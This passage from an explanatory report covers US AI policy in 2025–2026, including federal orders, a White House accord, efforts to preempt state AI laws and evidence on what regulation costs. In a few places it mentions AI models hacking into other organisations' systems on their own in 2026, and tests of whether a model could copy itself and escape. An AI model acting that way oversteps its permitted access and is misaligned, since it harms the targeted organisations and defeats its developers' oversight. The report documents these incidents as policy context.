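The plan also calls for agencies to prepare for AI failures. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre for sharing warnings about AI-related security threats, and the government's standard procedures for cyber incidents would cover AI systems. The plan mostly covers AI breaking down or coming under attack. It does not cover an AI system breaking into other computers on its own, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

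The plan gave export controls more space than any of these subjects except testing. It recommended exploring chips with features that confirm their location, so that officials could tell whether the chips had reached a prohibited country. It also called for new controls on parts for chip-making machines, because existing controls covered the major systems but left out many of their components. The United States could impose tariffs on allies that supplied what it withheld.

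These controls are also regulations, and they cost American companies sales. The administration accepted that cost because it intended the controls to slow China, whereas domestic safety rules might slow the United States. This position is consistent if winning the race matters most. It also means that the White House opposed caution only when it thought caution would hold back the United States.

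The governments at Bletchley were particularly worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The plan addresses the first two, but mentions disinformation mainly to call for deleting the word from the risk framework. It includes research on controlling AI systems but otherwise omits Bletchley's warning that people might lose control of advanced AI. The administration had narrowed the official list of dangers to those that fit national security.

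### How people described the plan

Officials promoted the AI race in a White House (2025) release. Rubio called winning it "non-negotiable", while Sacks also spoke of putting workers at the centre and avoiding "Orwellian uses of AI". On the day the plan was published, Lima-Strong (2025) emphasised its deregulation in *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan*, which has a subtitle about "gutting rules", and wrote that the plan widened the administration's break with Biden's focus on AI safety.

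He was right about the rhetoric and about most of the first chapter. The break was smaller on testing, because CAISI was to continue much of the work of Biden's institute. The summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is more complete, listing the removal of regulations along with interpretability research, evaluations and biosecurity. Readers could describe the same 28 pages as an attack on safety policy or as a safety policy presented in unfriendly terms. The plan was not binding, so which description was better depended on what agencies did next. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the plan in September 2025.

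### The June 2026 order on frontier models

The administration's largest step on frontier AI came almost a year later and nearly failed. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead in AI, according to binarybreakaway's newsletter *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). Sacks, who had left his post by then, had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

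Trump signed a revised version 12 days later. Accounts differ on how much had changed. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the requested period of access to advanced models before publication fell from 90 days in an earlier draft to a month in the final order. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the postponed draft "nearly identical". Both accounts could be right if the 90-day version predated the postponed draft, or if the rest of the text stayed the same.

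The final text is Executive Order 14409, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns the government's own computers. Trump gave agencies 30 days to strengthen their defences and to create a clearing house where officials and companies could find and fix software flaws together. He then set out a way for the government to examine frontier models:

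1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether its model qualifies.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
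5. The government and the developer together choose partners for early access, so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public, so the government could have a model for considerably longer than a month before ordinary customers do. Anthropic was already doing something similar. It had limited its Mythos model to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and announced 150 more on the day Trump signed, according to Fortune (2026).

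Trump's order selects models in a way that addresses one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047. Biden and the California legislature had used computing power as a sign of danger. Under Trump's order, officials assess what a model can do, so a small but capable model could qualify and a huge but harmless one would not. But the test covers only cyber abilities. The order would not cover a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking, whereas Biden's reporting rule would have covered it if its training had used enough computing power. Because the test is classified, a developer may not know whether its model is near the threshold until it asks.

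Trump asked for more than Biden in one respect, because officials can learn more from access to a model than from the developer's test results that Biden had required. But Trump left the access optional. He also ruled out using this section of the order to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause stops officials from reading a licensing power into the order, but it doesn't prevent Congress from passing a licensing law, and it doesn't mention incident reports.

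In another section, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a similar approach in 2024, saying that the government should prosecute criminals and leave models alone.

The language was calmer than in 2025. Trump wrote that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but also that advanced AI brought "new national security considerations". An accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" and claims that Trump had struck "the right balance between innovation and national security". This talk of balance fits the cost argument. Trump's remark in May was stronger because it treated an order to examine AI models as a possible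 threat to the country's lead.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order, according to Fortune. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who helps lead the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed it with reservations. BGR said some people might dispute the 30-day period but called a voluntary framework "a workable starting point".

Outsiders soon had trouble judging whether the framework worked. Agencies had until 1 August to design it, and on 9 September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to models. Officials could publish the rules for taking part, so that people could see whether every company was treated the same, and still reasonably keep secret any test for hacking ability, which could help hackers if published.

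### The White House accord

On 29 September, after the summer's incidents, Trump signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

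Each company promised four layers of protection. It would monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any unintended hacking into systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked. An independent auditor or evaluator would assess the safeguards, and a committee of independent board members would receive the findings and make sure the company fixed any problems.

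The outside auditor is the most surprising part. SB 1047 would have required an outside audit every year, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Lawmakers then left audits out of SB 53. Two years after SB 1047 was vetoed, the same three companies voluntarily promised to use an outside auditor. They may have objected to the bill's penalties and state enforcement more than to its audits. They may also have changed their minds once models had started breaking into other companies.

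The accord is weaker than a law because it isn't legally enforceable and, under its terms, the auditors report to the company's own board. A company could hire a lenient auditor, or ignore a critical one, and the public might never know. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in the *Axios* article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

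The signatories left room for legislation. "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," they wrote, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. This was an unusual position for an administration that had promised to remove AI rules. At the same event, Trump again described AI as a race. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, adding that there would probably be no second place. He also ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, which is why later government documents refer to "SI".

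### The Super Intelligence Force

Within a week the administration had a body to oversee its policy, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The group's duties included preparing for the dangers of AI, though Vance had told leaders in Paris twenty months earlier to focus on opportunity.

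The Force would have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, the Wall Street Journal reported, according to an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). As the headline indicates, it would also guard against too much regulation. Another of its tasks was to draw up "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, an opinion piece in Mint. Its author considered this a good start for a government that had until recently paid little attention to overseeing the industry.

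Giving one group both jobs could be sensible, since somebody has to weigh a model's danger against the burden of a rule. It could also discourage the group from recommending strong rules, because its members would be judging their own proposals against an instruction to avoid overregulation. Much depends on whether they take that instruction to mean choosing rules carefully or having none.

The Force started work in mid-October and told AI companies to report incidents in which their systems misbehaved. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The tone was much less optimistic than in Paris. But an instruction from a White House group does not by itself create a legal duty for a private company. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers,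 and California can fine large developers that break SB 53's reporting rules. A federal reporting duty would need a similar legal basis.

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, is the department's main contact with Clayton's group and takes over the work of an earlier AI task force. The memorandum includes both halves of the 2025 plan, directing the department to prevent misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies that break the law, and to advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

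Prosecutors may find misuse easier to deal with than the events that had caused alarm that summer. Criminal hacking laws generally require a person to act knowingly or intentionally, and there may be no such person when a model breaks into another company during a test that its developer set up badly. Rules requiring developers to secure their tests would address that case more directly. The Force's report, due around mid-February 2027, could recommend such rules.

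## The federal effort to stop state AI laws

Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate rejected it. Three weeks later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which took the much weaker step of threatening to withhold AI funding from states with rules it considered burdensome. President Trump renewed the effort to stop state laws with an executive order in December 2025. A year later, his administration had helped stop a bill in Utah and had sued over a law in Colorado, but Congress had not overridden any state's AI law.

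### Sam Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea of stopping state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to Cruz's committee on 8 May, almost two years after he first appeared before senators.

On 16 May 2023 Altman had told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that if AI went wrong, it could go quite wrong. He recommended a new federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also asked for independent audits and for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape.

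In 2025 Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and made developers seek government approval in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He added that OpenAI would struggle to comply with 50 different sets of state rules, and asked for a single "light touch" federal framework. The EU's AI Act doesn't make developers of general-purpose models get approval before release, so the requirement Cruz described was closer to Altman's own 2023 proposal than to European law.

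Altman's 2025 answer combined the patchwork argument with the danger and race arguments, because the question was about losing to China. He did not make the priority argument, that approval rules are worse than what AI might do. It is unclear why he changed his mind. A licence might have protected OpenAI when it was well ahead and hurt it once rivals had caught up, or he may have given each committee the answer it wanted.

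### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium in the budget bill that Trump called his "big, beautiful bill". The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. A state could still have prosecuted a fraudster who used a chatbot, for example, but could not have enforced a rule that companies must tell patients when a chatbot is answering them.

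The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium, which was a few paragraphs in a huge bill on taxes and spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known it contained the moratorium and would otherwise have voted no.

A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but its provisions must mainly concern money, so Cruz turned the ban into a funding condition. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes the text his committee released on 5 June, which linked a ten-year pause to $500 million of new money for Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD). BEAD is a $42 billion federal programme that brings fast internet to places without it. Shared equally, the new money came to about $10 million a state.

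Cruz then negotiated a milder, five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. She abandoned the deal and, with another Republican and two Democrats, proposed removing the clause, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Early on 1 July, during a 27-hour voting session, the Senate approved the removal 99 to 1. Later that day Vice President Vance broke a 50–50 tie to pass the rest of the bill, according to Inside Privacy.

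The vote made opposition to the clause look broader than it was. Cruz voted to remove his own clause once he had lost, and the only senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed the budget bill as a whole. But the Republicans needed only 50 votes to keep the clause, because Vance could break a tie, and they could not get 50 even with 53 senators.

### Why Republicans turned it down

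White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the moratorium, and it was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen also supported it, saying it would prevent an unworkable patchwork of state laws, according to Bellan's *US Senate removes controversial ‘AI moratorium’ from budget bill* (2025).

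Some Republican senators thought their states already had valuable AI laws, and others objected that the pause put popular internet grants at risk (Axios, 2025). Tennessee, for example, had passed a law in 2024 to stop people cloning musicians' voices. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, Blackburn said the clause "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass child safety and privacy laws before it blocked the states from acting.

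Andreessen had said that large firms gain from rules, but Blackburn thought they would gain from having none. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also asked Senate leaders to drop the clause, even though they supported Trump and the rest of the budget bill.

The moratorium's main weakness was that it would have suspended state laws for ten years, in a field that changes every few months, and put nothing in their place. The patchwork argument supports a single national rule, which the moratorium did not provide. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made that objection in the New York Times in June, calling the moratorium too blunt. Cruz blamed the defeat on China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". Newser noted that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed him.

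Republicans were mostly defending laws about children, artists and fraud. The race argument did not persuade them to give up protections that their own voters had asked for, but their votes don't show that they rejected the argument in general or would have supported a bill like SB 1047.

### Sacks on "doomers" and on Anthropic

On 9 August 2025 Sacks argued on X that the fears behind AI regulation were mistaken. He wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", using a mocking term for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. He said they had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the best models performed about equally well and companies kept overtaking one another.

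He was right that no company had pulled far ahead. But close competition is weak evidence against the other fears, because several companies could each build a model that helps terrorists or escapes its developer's control. His observation also undermines the race argument, which depends on a lost lead being hard to regain.

On 14 October Sacks replied to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described his fear of the systems that companies were building. Sacks said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", by which he meant that it was frightening officials into writing rules that suited it. He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

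Amodei answered a week later. He wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also wrote that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He said that Anthropic preferred a national standard and had praised much of the AI Action Plan.

Amodei's point about revenue is nearly right, since SB 53 exempts smaller firms from its heaviest duties but still imposes others on them. Sacks offered no evidence that Anthropic had caused the wave of state bills, most of which had nothing to do with frontier models. The company had not even fully endorsed SB 1047. Still, a company known for caution may benefit when the law requires caution from everyone, even if its fears are sincere.

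Neither statement meets the definition of the priority argument. In August Sacks said that a prediction had failed, without calling caution a threat. In October he cited harm to start-ups from regulation, but did not compare it with any harm from AI. Together the statements come close to the argument, because if the feared catastrophe is imaginary, any real damage done by guarding against it must be worse. But readers have to draw that conclusion themselves, and Sacks did not dismiss every danger of AI. He had warned of "Orwellian uses" when the action plan came out.

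### The executive order of December 2025

Congressional leaders tried that autumn to add preemption to the annual defence bill and gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump told his officials to put pressure on the states in other ways:

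- The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a review naming "onerous" state laws, including any that made AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or forced companies to disclose information unconstitutionally.
- States on that list would lose their share of the BEAD money left over after building networks. Other agencies would consider giving grants only to states that had no such laws or promised not to enforce them.
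- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard to override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its ban on deceptive business practices displaced state law.
- Sacks and Kratsios would draft a law for Congress.

Trump's order again tied broadband money to states' AI laws, an approach that had made senators nervous in June. Cruz had wanted Congress to attach a condition to new funds, but Trump was attaching one to money that Congress had already provided for other purposes. A state could argue in court that only Congress may add such a condition, which may be why the order limits the penalty to what federal law allows.

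Trump responded to the moratorium's defeat by promising a "minimally burdensome national standard", so this time the plan included a replacement for state laws, at least on paper. He also told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or the states' own use of AI. Those exceptions covered only the draft law and did not limit the task force.

In the order, Trump calls state regulation "excessive" and says it "thwarts" an imperative to win a race with adversaries. The White House published a stronger version of this argument the same day in *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which quotes Trump saying that overregulation by states was "threatening to undermine" economic growth. Without one federal standard, he said, "China will easily catch us in the AI race."

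Here the danger argument depends on the race argument, and Trump again made no comparison with the dangers of AI. His prediction is also hard to believe as it stands, because the United States was ahead without ever having had a federal AI standard. Trump did not say which state law would end that lead, or how. That same month his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China, although none had shipped by then. That many chips would probably help Chinese developers more than a California reporting rule would hinder American ones.

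### What "over 1,000" bills amounted to

The White House supported its claim of a patchwork by citing the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators had introduced. A bill that fails costs companies only what they spend on lobbying. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wants preemption, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, became law.

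Very few of the 131 were about frontier models. When Trump signed his order, California's SB 53 was the only state law written for frontier developers, and it had not yet taken effect. New York's governor signed the second later that month, and Illinois added the third in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Other state laws affect some developers. A 2024 Colorado law placed duties on companies that make or use AI for decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and credit, and New York requires companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine. But a company training a large model in late 2025 faced nowhere near 50 sets of state rules, let alone 1,000.

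The patchwork argument is stronger for companies that sell products to the public. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a good example that Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, gave at a debate on 1 December 2026. Some online safety laws require a service to check its users' ages, while others restrict the personal information it would need to do so. Schruers thought small businesses would suffer most and some services would leave the strictest states. A national rule would solve that problem, though it need not override state laws about catastrophic risk.

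The CCIA also estimates that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity, and nobody independent has checked it.

### Utah, Colorado and Minnesota

The order's first notable target was a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who once worked at Google. It would have required developers above the 10^26 threshold, the same as California's, to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the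 bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Trump had complained about excessive rules, ideological bias and states reaching beyond their borders. Fiefia's bill was much like the law that Anthropic and Meta had both accepted in California, and had nothing to do with bias. The letter suggests that the administration objected to almost any state rule for frontier developers, however light. Opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't stop Fiefia from winning the Republican primary that followed, though many things decide a primary. He beat a sitting senator by 69.5% to 30.5% and plans to bring the bill back.

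Trump had singled out Colorado's 2024 law, claiming that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false answers. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. The state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court ruled, with one that mostly requires companies to notify people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

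On 1 July, more than three months after Trump's deadline, the FTC asked for comments on the policy statement he had ordered. The agency argued that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict, though Colorado had already repealed its law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

If a hiring program scores one group of applicants lower than another, a state may make the employer correct the scores. On the FTC's theory, the correction could be a deception because it changes what the program "truthfully" calculated. But a score is a prediction, and the original may have been inaccurate. An employer who knows about the correction has not been deceived either. EPIC's simpler objection is that the FTC has no power to displace state law.

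In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make nude images of people. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a federal judge was considering whether to block the ban. The White House had boasted in December about a federal law against deepfake exploitation, and the EU added a ban on such tools to its AI Act that summer. Whatever its legal merits, xAI's case has little to do with competition with China.

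Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force on 9 January, and in October the Justice Department merged it into the Super Intelligence Task Force, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new group took over the earlier one's staff and open cases.

### New York and Illinois

State laws on frontier AI meanwhile became more alike. New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the first version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. It barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December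 on the understanding that legislators would change it, and in March 2026 she signed a replacement modelled on California's SB 53. The replacement dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

Illinois passed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, with five votes against it in the Senate and none in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The three laws impose their heaviest duties at the same thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and differ mainly on the points below.

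| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reporting imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Largest fine for one violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in 2027, safety frameworks and audits in 2028 |

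A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. It still has to deal with three sets of officials, and New York and Illinois both require it to register and, every three months, to summarise the risks of using its own models internally. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford this paperwork. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal rule, if one is ever adopted, provided the rule includes independent audits.

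The audits are the largest addition. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own safety framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, admitted in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) that a company could follow a poor framework and still release something risky. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. Illinois also copied California's narrow definition of a reportable incident, so a company may not have to report it there either if its model breaks into another company without hurting anyone.

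OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047, partly because it wanted one set of federal rules. Now its representative told Illinois senators that aligned state laws could create "a de facto national direction of travel". OpenAI still preferred federal rules, but it no longer described state laws as a threat to growth.

### Congress in 2026

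The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on 20 March, asking again for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The CCIA welcomed it. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

Legislators then sought a narrower measure. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated the draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed a three-year freeze in a House draft called the Great American AI Act, warning that technology companies would "weaponize" it in court. Fiefia later said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

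Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations and would bar states from placing new duties on them concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Those are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that use AI and their protections for children. Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September not to preempt any state AI laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

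The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027, and on 19 November Trahan proposed a different kind of preemption. Under her new outline, federal law would set a minimum standard and override only weaker state laws. If Congress required incidents to be reported within ten days, for example, that deadline would replace California's 15 days but not New York's 72 hours. This would raise the minimum everywhere but leave companies with some of the differences they complain about. Someone would also have to decide which of two laws is stricter when each is tougher on a different point.

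Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of November, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Trump could veto her bill, and Democrats would need Republican votes to override him. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, and Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate.

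## Does caution cost prosperity and national standing?

By the end of 2025 Trump was saying that state AI rules threatened economic growth and would let China catch up. Draghi had said that Europe's technology laws were killing its companies. Neither estimated the damage. But economists have measured how an earlier technology law affected investment, and several groups have estimated what AI rules cost the companies that follow them. The harm from too little caution was mostly hypothetical until 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems and OpenAI twice stopped training its best models.

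### What a privacy law did to start-ups

The best evidence that technology rules reduce innovation comes from the GDPR, the EU privacy law that Vance criticised in Paris. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared changes in venture capital deals in Europe and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019, so that a worldwide boom or slump in investment would not distort the result.

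After enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began, European ventures made 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to INFORMS (2021), which published the study. The fall was about 31% for firms that depended heavily on data, 34% for early-stage deals and 30% for firms up to three years old, and it was largest in the first six months. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. The study, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, also reports in its abstract that European firms raised less money.

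This design can exaggerate Europe's loss. If an investor moved a deal from Berlin to Boston, the gap between Europe and America grew by two deals, though Europe lost only one. The data also end less than a year after enforcement began, too early to show whether investors returned once lawyers worked out what the law required.

Two of the economists later looked at who had stopped investing. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) compared industries that depend heavily on data with those that don't, and Europe with the United States. In Europe's data-heavy industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in relative terms. Established American investors also led fewer rounds. Lead investors evaluate the company and organise the other investors, so start-ups lose that help as well as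 money.

The largest estimate of the GDPR's cost concerns mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and launches of new ones fell by 47.2%. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so consumers lost little. The missing launches mattered more, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as launches did, which suggests that the law prevented popular apps as well as unpopular ones.

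Janßen and colleagues then used a model of how people choose apps to estimate that, in the long run, consumers lose 32% of the value they would otherwise have got from apps. They acknowledge that this doesn't count the value of better privacy. In their 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

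Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google's own cleanup, rather than the law, probably explained most of the missing apps. Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps on a larger scale than before. The Play Store then lost 116,654 apps in a single day, more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store did not lose a third of its apps, and Europe provided less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so a European law was an unlikely reason for developers around the world to leave.

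The Oxford researchers' reply seriously weakens the figure for apps that disappeared. It weakens the figure for launches less, because Janßen and colleagues found that launches on Apple's store also fell by half, which Google's clear-out can't explain. But launches had begun to fall on both stores in 2017. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law. That is plausible, but something else that affected both stores could have contributed. The GDPR probably prevented many new apps, but the exact share is uncertain.

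### From privacy law to frontier models

These results don't apply directly to rules for frontier models. The GDPR covers almost any firm that handles Europeans' personal data and limits how they make money. In the German survey, 38% of the developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. A rule that makes a developer test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons does not cause start-ups to lose customers.

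The two kinds of law also cover different firms. The GDPR hurt young companies most. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that American frontier AI bills tend to exempt such companies by setting high thresholds for compute, cost or revenue.

The app study is more relevant to rules about how companies use AI. Thousands of small developers are now trying out AI tools for hiring, medicine or teaching, and most will fail, as most apps do. A fixed cost for each attempt reduces the number of attempts, including the few that would have succeeded. Dean Ball had this worry in 2024 when he argued that rules on uses would burden ordinary businesses. The evidence supports his argument more than it supports Newsom's suggestion that California should focus on uses instead of the largest models.

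Uncertainty could deter investment under both kinds of law. Jia, Jin and Wagman suggested that some investors held back because they didn't know what compliance required or how strictly each country would enforce the GDPR. The EU repeated the mistake of leaving firms uncertain when the AI Act's technical standards came late. A short, clear rule with a known deadline may therefore deter less investment than a milder but unclear one.

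### Estimates of what AI rules cost

The best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost is one of the least reliable. In a Center for Data Innovation press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller claimed that the Commission's 2021 draft would also cut AI investment by almost 20%. The calculation relied on a finding that compliance could add 17% to the cost of an AI system.

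That 17% came from a study for the European Commission by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and its partners. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS objected that Mueller's group had applied the figure to all AI spending, when it was meant only for high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of the total, and only for companies that did none of the required work already. If Mueller's other assumptions are right, applying the cost to a tenth of systems gives about €3 billion over five years, not €31 billion. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still gives 17% as a possible share of "the total expense of an AI system", with no mention of high-risk systems.

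CEPS estimated that a company needing a new quality management system (documented procedures for checking its products) would pay €193,000–330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it, a significant cost for a small firm. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece against the rules, gives a higher figure for a company with 50 workers that makes AI for a regulated product: €320,000–600,000 at first, then up to €150,000 a year. If the average worker costs that company €60,000 a year, the initial cost is 11–20% of its annual payroll. The argument that the rules favour incumbents is strong here, since a large manufacturer could easily pay the same amount.

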